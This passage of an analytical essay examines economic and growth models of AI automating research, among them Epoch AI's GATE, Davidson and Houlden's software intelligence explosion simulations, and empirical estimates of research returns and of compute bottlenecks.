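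GATE's automation module uses Davidson's gap. Once training compute passes a threshold, the share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of that compute until it reaches 100%. With a 10,000-fold gap and almost nothing automated at the start, every 2.5-fold increase in training compute automates roughly another 10% of tasks. Running the AI takes separate compute, by default 10^24 operations a year for one AI worker on the hardest tasks. GATE assumes that 10^28 operations a year were available for running AI at the start of 2025, enough for only 10,000 such workers, compared with a human labour force of 3.6 billion.

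Unlike the equation in which AI systems replace researchers, GATE uses research spending as its input instead of research labour, whether the money pays for people or AI. Doubling a research budget raises the rate of progress by only about 10%. Under the default returns, keeping progress at a constant rate after each doubling of efficiency takes nearly five times the previous budget for software and about one and a half times for chips. GATE also caps software efficiency, by default at 10,000 times its 2025 level. The main feedback therefore runs through the economy and chip production, and software alone is unlikely to produce runaway growth.

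Epoch AI announced the model in March 2025 and reported growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year during the period of automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in the default simulation, world output may grow by more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, the usual definition of "explosive" in this literature, requires AI that can do about 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had not expected so much growth so long before full automation.

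The CES ceiling helps explain these numbers. Labour contributes to output with an exponent of 0.65 in GATE's defaults, so with unlimited AI workers and no new capital, output can reach at most (1 − f)^(−1.65) times what people alone would produce. Moving from 30% to 40% automation raises that limit by 29%, which allows growth of 29% if the move takes one year but about 5% a year if it takes five. Growth at 30% automation therefore depends heavily on how quickly the automated share is rising, which depends on how quickly the planner builds computing capacity.

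### Can anyone spend and build that fast?

GATE's planner spends far faster than real investors. The default simulation puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. It also forecasts 23% growth in 2027. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, that figure alarmed the hosts. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the forecast extremely unlikely.

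They defend the scale of the investment on the grounds that the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year and full automation would redirect much of that to AI, so even an enormous investment could be worthwhile if it brought automation sooner. They suggest that real investors may hold back because competitors would share the benefits, because automation might stall, or because governments might regulate or tax the returns. When they simulated the first two reasons, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far too high. They write that they are not entirely sure what causes the remaining difference.

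Potlogea and Ho also tested how much such frictions would slow growth. They made research spending less rewarding to investors, had the planner believe there was a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and assumed that displaced workers could never move to other tasks. With all three frictions in place and AI able to do 40% of tasks, growth was still 12% a year, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

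This is good evidence that the acceleration does not depend on one optimistic setting. But even the slower simulation assumes far more investment than anyone has made, and faster investment produces faster automation, so I would not read its 12% as a forecast for the actual economy at 40% automation.

Spending also cannot outpace the economy indefinitely. Epoch AI's forecast that computing could take more than 10% of world output implies a one-time rise of about 50-fold. At the eightfold annual growth in Davidson's example, spending would reach that level in under two years. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the economy, and further acceleration has to come from output or research.

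Physical construction is the other common objection. A chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production, according to a survey of 635 projects that GATE's builders used. They represent such delays as a rising price. If x is the computing added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the default cost, compared with the ordinary price, is

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x.

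Adding 10% to the stock costs about a third more than the ordinary price. Adding 100% costs ten times the ordinary price, and adding 300% costs a hundred times. A planner who expects to capture trillions of dollars can still pay these prices, but in reality no amount of money can produce a finished factory by next month. GATE acknowledges that limits on electricity and advanced chip manufacturing may need to be modelled explicitly.

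GATE also assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task. Epoch AI concedes that many jobs would need robots, which someone must also build. Potlogea and Ho respond that other critics find the model too cautious because it rules out a software intelligence explosion and holds technology outside AI constant. Letting AI improve technology in general would often have produced hyperbolic growth, which their method of calculating the planner's choices could not easily handle. Both criticisms have merit, but the errors they identify may not cancel out.

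### Research fields that speed each other up

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model how progress in one field raises the productivity of research in others, and how higher output pays for more research in every field. They derive a condition under which these feedback loops together overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

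A version with several fields follows from the Jones equation. Let αᵢⱼ be the percentage by which research input in field i rises when technology in field j improves by 1%. Multiplying this by the returns to research in field i gives

Mᵢⱼ = rᵢ αᵢⱼ,

the number of doublings in field i that one doubling in field j makes possible. These numbers form a feedback matrix, and growth is superexponential when its largest eigenvalue is above 1. The eigenvalue is the factor by which the whole set of improvements grows from one round of feedback to the next. With a single field and fully automated research, the condition reduces to r > 1.

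Take two fields, with invented numbers:

| | From one doubling of software efficiency | From one doubling of chip efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Further doublings of software efficiency | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Further doublings of chip efficiency | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Neither software nor chips can sustain progress alone. A doubling of software efficiency leads to 0.7 of another doubling, then 0.49, and so on until progress fades. Chip progress fades faster, because each doubling leads to only 0.6 of another. Together, though, they can keep accelerating. Suppose software has just improved by 1 doubling and chips by 0.8. Software next gains 0.7 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.1 doublings, and chips gain 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. Both gains are 10% larger than before, and the next round adds another 10%, because the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these four coefficients is 1.1.

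Two fields that each fall short of 1 can together sustain progress when the product of their cross-effects exceeds the product of their shortfalls. Here 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which is more than 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If better software helped chip research only half as much, the first product would drop to 0.10 and the eigenvalue to 0.97, so progress would no longer sustain itself. If higher output then financed enough research to add 0.05 to every entry in the matrix, the eigenvalue would rise to 1.07, enough for progress to sustain itself again.

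Earlier work by the economists Trammell and Korinek supports the economic loop. They concluded that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed up this change but might not produce it alone.

In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that fully automating software research and 5% of work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Davidson's earlier estimate of r for hardware, 5.2, suggests why so little automation outside software might be enough. Suppose software has an r of 0.8, too low for its progress to keep accelerating alone, and AI does 5% of chip research. If AI work can make up for scarce human work (σ = 1), chip research adds 5.2 × 0.05 = 0.26 to the eigenvalue, raising it from 0.8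 to 1.06, above the threshold of 1.

People would still do 95% of the chip research in that example, and much depends on whether their work can limit progress on the rest. With σ = 1, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises chip research output by 41%, and further increases keep raising it. With GATE's σ of 0.61, even infinite AI labour in 5% of the tasks raises effective research labour by only 14%, after which the loop through chips stops contributing. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that their result survives bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. But AI would then be doing a growing share of the work, so the initial 5% would no longer describe how much automation the explosion needs.

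Construction delays affect the timing of this result more than the condition for it. If new factories take two years to build, each round still makes the same number of improvements possible, but six years leaves time for only about three generations of factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, which requires the most building.

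The same reasoning applies to organisations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that improvements shared between research groups can make the whole ecosystem self-amplifying even when no single group is. People have some control over this sharing, since companies decide what to publish and whom to sell to.

The links between fields are harder to estimate than a field's own returns, because they depend on how much chip research AI can do and how much of the resulting income goes back into research. Cunningham and colleagues say that work remains to model software, hardware and data as separate sectors and to estimate the condition with economic feedback.

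## Models in which AI replaces every researcher

Chip factories and investors matter much less if AI can keep improving its own software on existing chips. Forethought, a research group, published two papers in 2025 on the case where this happens and people do none of the research. In the first, the source of the toy model of AI researchers writing papers, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether progress would keep accelerating. In the second, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ask how fast progress would become and how far it would go.

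### Eth and Davidson's case that r decides

Eth and Davidson estimate that a company able to train a leading AI system in 2025 could probably then run hundreds of thousands of copies on the same chips, because training a system takes far more computing than running one copy. They expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. Those copies would equal millions of top researchers only if each worked as well as one. The first systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of processing to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect falling costs to close that gap soon. Their rough guess is that software efficiency would double every one or two months, instead of about every six.

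That drop happens only once, and whether doublings keep getting shorter depends on r. If r is 3 and no work is duplicated, a first doubling of one month is followed by doublings of 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r never fell, the infinite series of doublings would take less than three months in total.

Eth and Davidson estimated r at roughly 1 to 4, using data on several kinds of software. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because the computing available for researchers' experiments also grew each year over the period studied. The new range is centered on 1 in proportional terms, so it doesn't settle whether r is above 1. They still judged a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely". *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* adds that the underlying measures of research input and output are very imperfect.

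All of this assumes that each doubling of cumulative research produces a fixed number, r, of doublings in efficiency. Eth and Davidson defend the assumption in an appendix. Ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more work. Each idea improves efficiency by some percentage, so a constant flow of ideas would produce exponential growth. These two rates need not be equal, so the equation needs an adjustable number to connect them. They also argue that a field with many separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others, tends to produce results in proportion to the logarithm of the work done.

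Eth and Davidson's empirical evidence is mostly indirect. In many industries, the cost of an item has fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of the total ever produced. This pattern has lasted for decades in transistors and solar panels, but it concerns production, and economists usually attribute much of it to what workers learn on the job. Eth and Davidson also point out that in the wider economy, research effort and income per person have both grown exponentially at different rates, as have the number of researchers and efficiency in AI.

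Much of this evidence would exist even if the relation were wrong. Any two quantities that grow exponentially give a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic axes, whether or not one causes the other. The chart would look the same if growth in computing had produced a good part of the efficiency gains. The relation would get a proper test only under full automation, when research labour would suddenly grow much faster than everything else. Eth and Davidson prefer their formula to the main alternatives, but they list it among the likelier sources of an error that would overturn their analysis. Ord finds singular growth harder to reach than models of this type suggest.

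### The inputs to the second model

"Full automation" could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better system or with a million far superior ones. Davidson and Houlden assume something in between, an AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Cognitive labour therefore rises 900-fold. "Software" in their model includes better data, fine-tuning and everything else that improves AI, except more computing.

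They extend the Jones equation by combining labour L with experimental compute E:

Ȧ = δ (L^α E^(1−α))^λ A^(1−β)

The exponent α is the weight of labour in research, and their median values imply an α of 0.5. With E fixed and L growing in proportion to A, the growth rate varies as A^(αλ−β). The condition for acceleration is still r > 1, but r is now αλ/β, the return to cognitive labour alone. The formula for the next doubling time is

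next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p = αλ.

The two papers also differ in what happens to r later. Davidson and Houlden lower it by the same amount at every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do on a fixed set of chips, so nothing in their model goes to infinity.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
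| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, which sets how quickly doubling times change | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A 900-fold rise in labour initially speeds up research by much less than that, because experimental compute stays the same and researchers working in parallel duplicate effort. In the equation, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because faster thinking doesn't add to the duplication. Together, these make research 15 times as fast.

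Davidson and Houlden compare this with the guesses of five AI researchers, who were asked how much such a workforce would speed up overall progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5, which corresponds to about 10 for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

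Davidson and Houlden start their estimate of the returns, r, at 1.4, based on the history of image-recognition software. They double it because efficient training also yields more capable systems, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They cut it to 3 because experimental compute stops growing, and then to 1.7 because there is no longer a steady supply of bigger machines, each of which had made new, easy discoveries possible. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse by 2030. Further corrections could still move the estimate either way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some earlier analyses put software progress too low, which makes an explosion look less likely than it should, but that they also ignored innovations that help mainly at larger scale.

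Davidson and Houlden use human learning as a reference point for how far AI training is from its limits. The brain performs an estimated 10^24 operations in thirty years of life. If a company used 10^28 operations to train its first fully automated researcher, training would be 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. They allow for a gap anywhere from a hundredfold to a millionfold.

Human learning has room for improvement too. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in perhaps 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second, which is very little data for a network of that size by the standards of language models. Davidson and Houlden list this and six other possible gains:

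| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more time on relevant material | at least 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
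| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

These multiply to between 10^4 and 10^14. Davidson and Houlden thought the upper figure was extremely high and suspected some double counting, so they reduced it to 10^10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat each factor of ten as a year of AI progress.

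### One run with the median values

Davidson and Houlden assume that software recently doubled every three months, in units where any improvement as useful as twice as many AI workers counts as a doubling. An eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling last about 11 days. They credit software with half of recent AI progress, so eight software doublings are worth one year of progress overall. That puts a limit 11 years away at 88 doublings. With the median values for the other inputs, the equations give this path:

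| AI progress so far, in years at the recent rate | Time elapsed | r | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days |
| 1 | 2.7 months | 1.09 | 9 days |
| 2 | 5.0 months | 0.98 | 9 days |
| 3 | 7.3 months | 0.87 | 10 days |
| 4 | 10.3 months | 0.76 | 14 days |
| 5 | 15.1 months | 0.65 | 27 days |

In the median case, the first year brings about 4.4 years' worth of progress, almost all of it from the initial speed-up. If every doubling had taken as long as the first, the total would still have been 4.0 years. Doubling times shorten by only a quarter before r falls below 1, a little under five months in, and then they lengthen again.

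The results change quickly as r moves away from the median. If r starts at 0.6, the first year yields about 1.5 years of progress. If it starts at 2.4, ten years of progress take five and a half months. The limit affects the first year less than r does. If the limit were half as far away, first-year progress would fall from 4.4 years to a little over three.

Davidson and Houlden draw all four inputs at random from their ranges, many times over, and report how often a given amount of progress fits into a short period:

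| AI progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, came three years before the model behind the first ChatGPT, which came three years before o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. A similar advance from systems that already match human researchers would take AI well beyond human ability in many fields. Davidson and Houlden do not expect 30 years of progress in one year without a fundamentally new approach to AI, because progress would probably reach its limits first.

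A growing supply of chips would speed all this up. In an online discussion of the paper, Davidson estimated that tripling computing power could double or triple the pace of the later, slower stage. He did not expect the extra computing power to prolong the explosion much, because progress slows fairly quickly once r is below 1.

### The missing people

Human labour in this model drops to zero at the threshold. Davidson and Houlden also state that nobody pauses to understand a new system, check its safety or assess legal risk. In the median run, software doubles every nine to eleven days for the first eight months. If the company stopped research for two weeks after each doubling to review the results, the first year would produce roughly 1.9 years of progress instead of 4.4. Their main model accounts for retraining only when setting the initial speed of progress. A variant in which training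 runs must get shorter as progress accelerates gives nearly the same probabilities.

The main model also leaves out the years in which people and AI work together. This could exaggerate the explosion, since mixed teams would already have made many of the easier discoveries. A second variant starts earlier, with AI adding 10% to the pace of software progress and its contribution rising to the full speed-up over five years. But the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. Davidson attributes the increase to different inputs. He and Houlden used a higher r and more distant limits because the variant starts with less advanced software, and he said the explosion would have been slower with the old values. The variant still doesn't model people's tasks separately, and includes their work only as part of a speed-up that rises on a fixed schedule.

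Suppose instead that 5% of research tasks still need a person after the threshold. If AI work can make up for scarce human work (σ = 1), r falls by 5%, from 1.2 to 1.14. Progress still accelerates at first, and would even if up to about 17% of tasks needed a person.

The result changes if the human tasks are a bottleneck. Eth and Davidson expect researchers to concentrate on whatever AI cannot yet do, which would ease the bottleneck considerably. With GATE's σ of 0.61 and everyone working on the remaining 5% of tasks, 900 AI workers per person raise effective labour about 480-fold, so much of the initial jump remains. But adding more AI workers could never raise it beyond about 2,000-fold, or about 100-fold if people cannot move between tasks.

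A cap on labour removes the feedback. If labour stayed at its initial 900-fold level, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last, and the first year would yield about 1.4 years of progress, which is still faster than the recent rate, even with no new chips. Making three years of progress in one year would require a larger initial speed-up, and making ten would be impossible under nearly all of the paper's inputs, unless AI kept taking over the remaining human tasks.

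### Precise sums with guessed inputs

One participant in the online discussion had read the paper twice and could not find an argument for its estimate of the limits. The participant asked why better learning algorithms should give a gain of 3 to 30 times, rather than 300 or three million, when known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. The participant also worried that forty pages of equations and simulations would lead hurried readers to overestimate the evidence, especially because Davidson had promised to show "exactly how big" the explosion would be.

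Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that the paper's length came from estimating each input in as many ways as possible. He agreed that his estimate of the distance to the limits was especially ungrounded. He had asked people with relevant knowledge to guess the possible gains in interviews, then had others review the result. He removed the word "exactly" and added stronger warnings about guesswork. He kept the simulation, arguing that explicit numbers let readers see what a set of assumptions implies and substitute their own. He also thought the paper had at least as much evidence behind it as earlier work on the question.

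Another participant then found that the upper end of the possible gains added up to 14 factors of ten, not the 12 Davidson had written. Davidson reran the model with the upper end raised from 10 to 16 factors of ten above human learning. The chance of three years' progress in one barely changed. The chance of ten years in one rose by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 15%, and the chance of 15 years in four months went from nearly zero to about 10%. The participant also questioned the paper's use of history as a reason for caution. Epoch AI had found no efficiency gain much above a hundredfold, but it had measured how much less computing developers needed to reach an old level of performance. The forecast depends on how much more a fixed amount of computing can achieve, and Davidson knew of no data on that.

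The critic is right that the simulation adds no evidence of its own. For example, the paper's 60% chance that progress will accelerate follows directly from the range chosen for r, since 58% of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale. An equally wide range centred on 1 would give 50%. The forecast of three years of progress in one year depends less on guesses about the limits, but it does depend on the initial speed-up. With a speed-up of 4 instead of 8, the median run gives only 2.4 years of progress in the first year. Davidson's defence is a better justification for using the model to calculate what given assumptions imply than for the probabilities it produced.

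### Many ordinary researchers and one brilliant one

The model measures progress by counting software as having doubled when a smarter system helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. A third participant doubted that ability could be converted into numbers of copies this way for long, because a few months into an explosion, the best AI researchers might make advances that no number of people working in parallel could make in a month.

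Davidson agreed that greater ability would probably drive most of the progress, which the model tries to include. Suppose that a modest improvement in researchers' ability speeds up research by half, as much as tripling their number would. The model assumes that every further improvement of that size speeds up research by half again. After enough steps, the equivalent number of ordinary researchers becomes absurdly large, and no real group of that size could do the work. The forecast depends instead on each improvement in ability continuing to speed up research by the same proportion. Davidson described the method as making two unrealistic assumptions that he hoped would roughly cancel.

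Davidson's own check showed that the evidence constrains that rate only loosely. His median inputs imply that ten times as much effective compute makes researchers four times as productive. A separate calculation, based partly on a survey of AI company researchers, gave a factor of 2.2. Davidson called the gap fairly big, though differences in method explain some of it. He thought he might have given too much weight to ability, and giving it less would lower r.

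The participant argued, by contrast, that the first system smarter than every person would find many ideas that were easy for it but had been nearly impossible for anyone before, so returns to ability could increase once ability exceeds the human range. Davidson suggested looking for signs of this among people by comparing the best researcher with the tenth best instead of with a typical one, and guessed that this would raise his estimate.

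## Measured returns to research, and whether computing can replace researchers

The r of 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden use began as an estimate for image-recognition software, and other forecasts built on the Jones equation use similar historical data. Economists have good records of progress and research effort for computer chips, but the records for AI software are patchy, so careful researchers can study the same decade and estimate r to be above or below 1.

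### Falling productivity behind a steady trend

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth of a technology into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. For chips, Moore's law amounts to constant growth of 35% a year, according to the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020). Keeping that rate steady took an 18-fold rise in research effort, so each researcher ended up contributing only about an eighteenth as much to growth as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found rising effort and falling productivity across a range of industries, products and firms.

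Falling research productivity is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it may seem, because it shows only that β is above zero. At the pace of Moore's law, chip density doubles 20 times in 40 years, while an 18-fold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings. Dividing the first number by the second gives an r of nearly 5, close to Davidson's 5.2 for graphics chips. If AI software had the same r, automated research would accelerate sharply even though each doubling took more work than the last. For the American economy as a whole, Jones's β of 3 implies an r of only a third, assuming λ = 1.

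### From two growth rates to an estimate of r

When growth is steady, the Jones equation makes r the ratio of two growth rates:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

where g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_R that of research input. Both are continuously compounded rates, so a quantity that triples every year has a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. If efficiency triples each year while research input doubles, r is 1.1/0.69, or 1.6.

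Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used published papers as their measure of research input. They counted papers on deep learning in two fields, language processing and computer vision, and fitted the Jones equation to those counts and to earlier estimates of how fast efficiency had grown. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, made an estimate for computer chess. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists these results beside Davidson and Houlden's:

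| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| AI software in general (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

The rows are not quite comparable. The chess range is a 95% interval calculated from a standard error of 0.15, Ho and Whitfill give 90% intervals, and Davidson and Houlden chose their range by judgement. Davidson and Houlden also lowered their figure to allow for a fixed supply of experimental compute, an adjustment the other three rows do not include.

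Estimates for other kinds of software vary just as widely. Forethought cites central values of 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Its rough figure for algorithms of all kinds is 4, based on typical efficiency rising by 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7%. Forethought advises taking this last figure "with an especially large grain of salt".

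Three of the four ranges in the table include 1, and the range for language models starts just above it. Uncertainty about efficiency alone can produce ranges this wide. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If research staff grew 2.3-fold a year, the central figure gives an r of about 1.2, and the ends of the interval give 2.2 and 0.7.

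It is also unclear whose research to count. The transformer, the design behind most language models, uses "residual connections" inspired by computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out academics, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly. Including them would lower g_R and raise r, possibly by a lot. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth in research and engineering staff across the whole sector at about 23% a year. With efficiency tripling each year, that would give an r of 5.3. But Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that ideas from outside the leading companies may be much less useful, since nobody knows whether they will work at the scale of the largest models.

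### How fast efficiency improves and research staff grow

The result from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues is usually rounded to a threefold gain a year, and most later estimates are higher. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated about 3.5-fold, counting some gains made after the main training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

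One way to estimate progress in AI software is to pick a level of performance and measure how much less computing developers needed to reach it each year. Few models reach any one level, so the estimate may depend on a single pair and be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the gain over a full year would be 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. Another way is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this by assuming that every company has equally good software at any given date. Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI article, now calls this assumption "clearly false" and reports Whitfill's argument that it could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

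Better data may explain much of the measured gain in efficiency. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so tenfold progress a year would make it about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' algorithms are not very different. Developers now filter their training text carefully and generate some of it with larger models. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the computing, not counting the computing used to train BERT. Some of the measured gain therefore depends on computing done elsewhere, which an automated company with a fixed set of chips would have to do on those chips.

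The results in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) are more awkward for estimates of r. Gundlach and colleagues trained older designs at several sizes, with and without particular innovations. A modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than an LSTM in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 operations, the advantage would be more than 20,000-fold. In total, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2-fold a year. Nearly all of it came from changes that help more as training runs grow, mainly the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Only a 2.6-fold gain, about 9% a year, was independent of scale.

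If that is right, the usual calculation credits researchers with gains that companies got by buying more chips, and those gains would end once the stock of chips stopped growing. Epoch AI thinks this makes a software intelligence explosion less likely. However, Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used 10^18 operations, 100,000 times fewer than the scale they drew conclusions about. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because computing was growing. If the supply of computing had been fixed, they would have had reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

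Staff numbers are easier to pin down. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, and Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of two- to threefold for the leading companies. These figures cover all employees, so they are accurate for research only if its share of the staff stayed the same. Dividing the logarithm of each efficiency gain by the logarithm of staff growth gives r:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if staff double each year | r if staff triple each year |
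|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, independent of scale) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2.2-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, all gains) | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling for both rates and get an r of exactly 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gets 1.07, partly by using the falling cost of running AI. Replacing the old threefold estimate with tenfold would slightly more than double r, moving it from the threshold to well above it. Epoch AI expects a "several-fold" rise, but the formula uses logarithms, which makes the increase smaller. The ratio also combines data from different periods, since most of the efficiency data end in 2023 and the staff figures begin in late 2022.

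### Experiments as the scarce input

People are the only research input considered so far, but AI researchers also need computing to test their ideas. The supply of computing was growing even faster than the number of staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing for the final training of released models, and the rest for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a product. A company that suddenly automated its research would have far more researchers but no more computing for their experiments.

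Ho and Whitfill estimated how this could affect r. OpenAI's spending on computing grew at a rate of 1.3, or about 3.7-fold a year, and its staff at a rate of 0.85. They estimated that about two-thirds of research spending goes to computing, so total research input grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15. Efficiency grew at 1.1, and dividing that by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96. If the supply of computing then stops growing, only the third of research input that comes from labour feeds back, so the effective r drops to about 0.3. Their estimate for language models would also fall to a third, from 1.89 to 0.63.

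That calculation assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for missing experiments (σ = 1). With σ below 1, there is a ceiling on how much faster research can go. In Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a σ of about 0.83 means that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If labour and computing have equal weight, GATE's σ of 0.61 lowers the ceiling to about threefold.

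Forethought offers several replies. Better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so if a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run an experiment of that size. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run begins and stop it as soon as the answer is clear, or concentrate on methods such as prompting, which need little computing.

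These replies work best if useful experiments can stay the same size while algorithms improve. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If researchers must test each idea on something close to the largest current model, cheaper training will not let them run more tests, because companies use the savings to train a more capable model, and researchers must then test on something close to that one.

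### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They first worked out what a software intelligence explosion would require at different values, assuming that AI can do everything a researcher does:

| Elasticity between labour and computing | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
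| σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r times labour's share of research above 1 |
| σ below 1 | β below 0 |

If β were below zero, each discovery would make the next percentage gain easier to find, and a fixed staff of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so in their view a σ below 1 more or less rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

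They estimated σ from what companies bought. If wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more computing per researcher, and the size of the shift shows how easily one can replace the other:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here K is the computing used for research, H the number of staff, w the wage and p the price of computing. The data are 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. By this estimate, labour and computing look like good substitutes, because the companies used about six times as much computing per employee when labour became twice as expensive relative to computing.

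Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest model:

E = xK/T

T is the computing used to train the leading model, and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If runs a thousandth of the size are just as informative, x is 1,000. The equation to estimate becomes

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

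Both versions use the same company purchases, but one uses the price of a unit of computing and the other the price of a near-frontier experiment. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted spending towards it, as buyers do with a substitute. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than the price of computing fell. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, as they would if these had no substitute.

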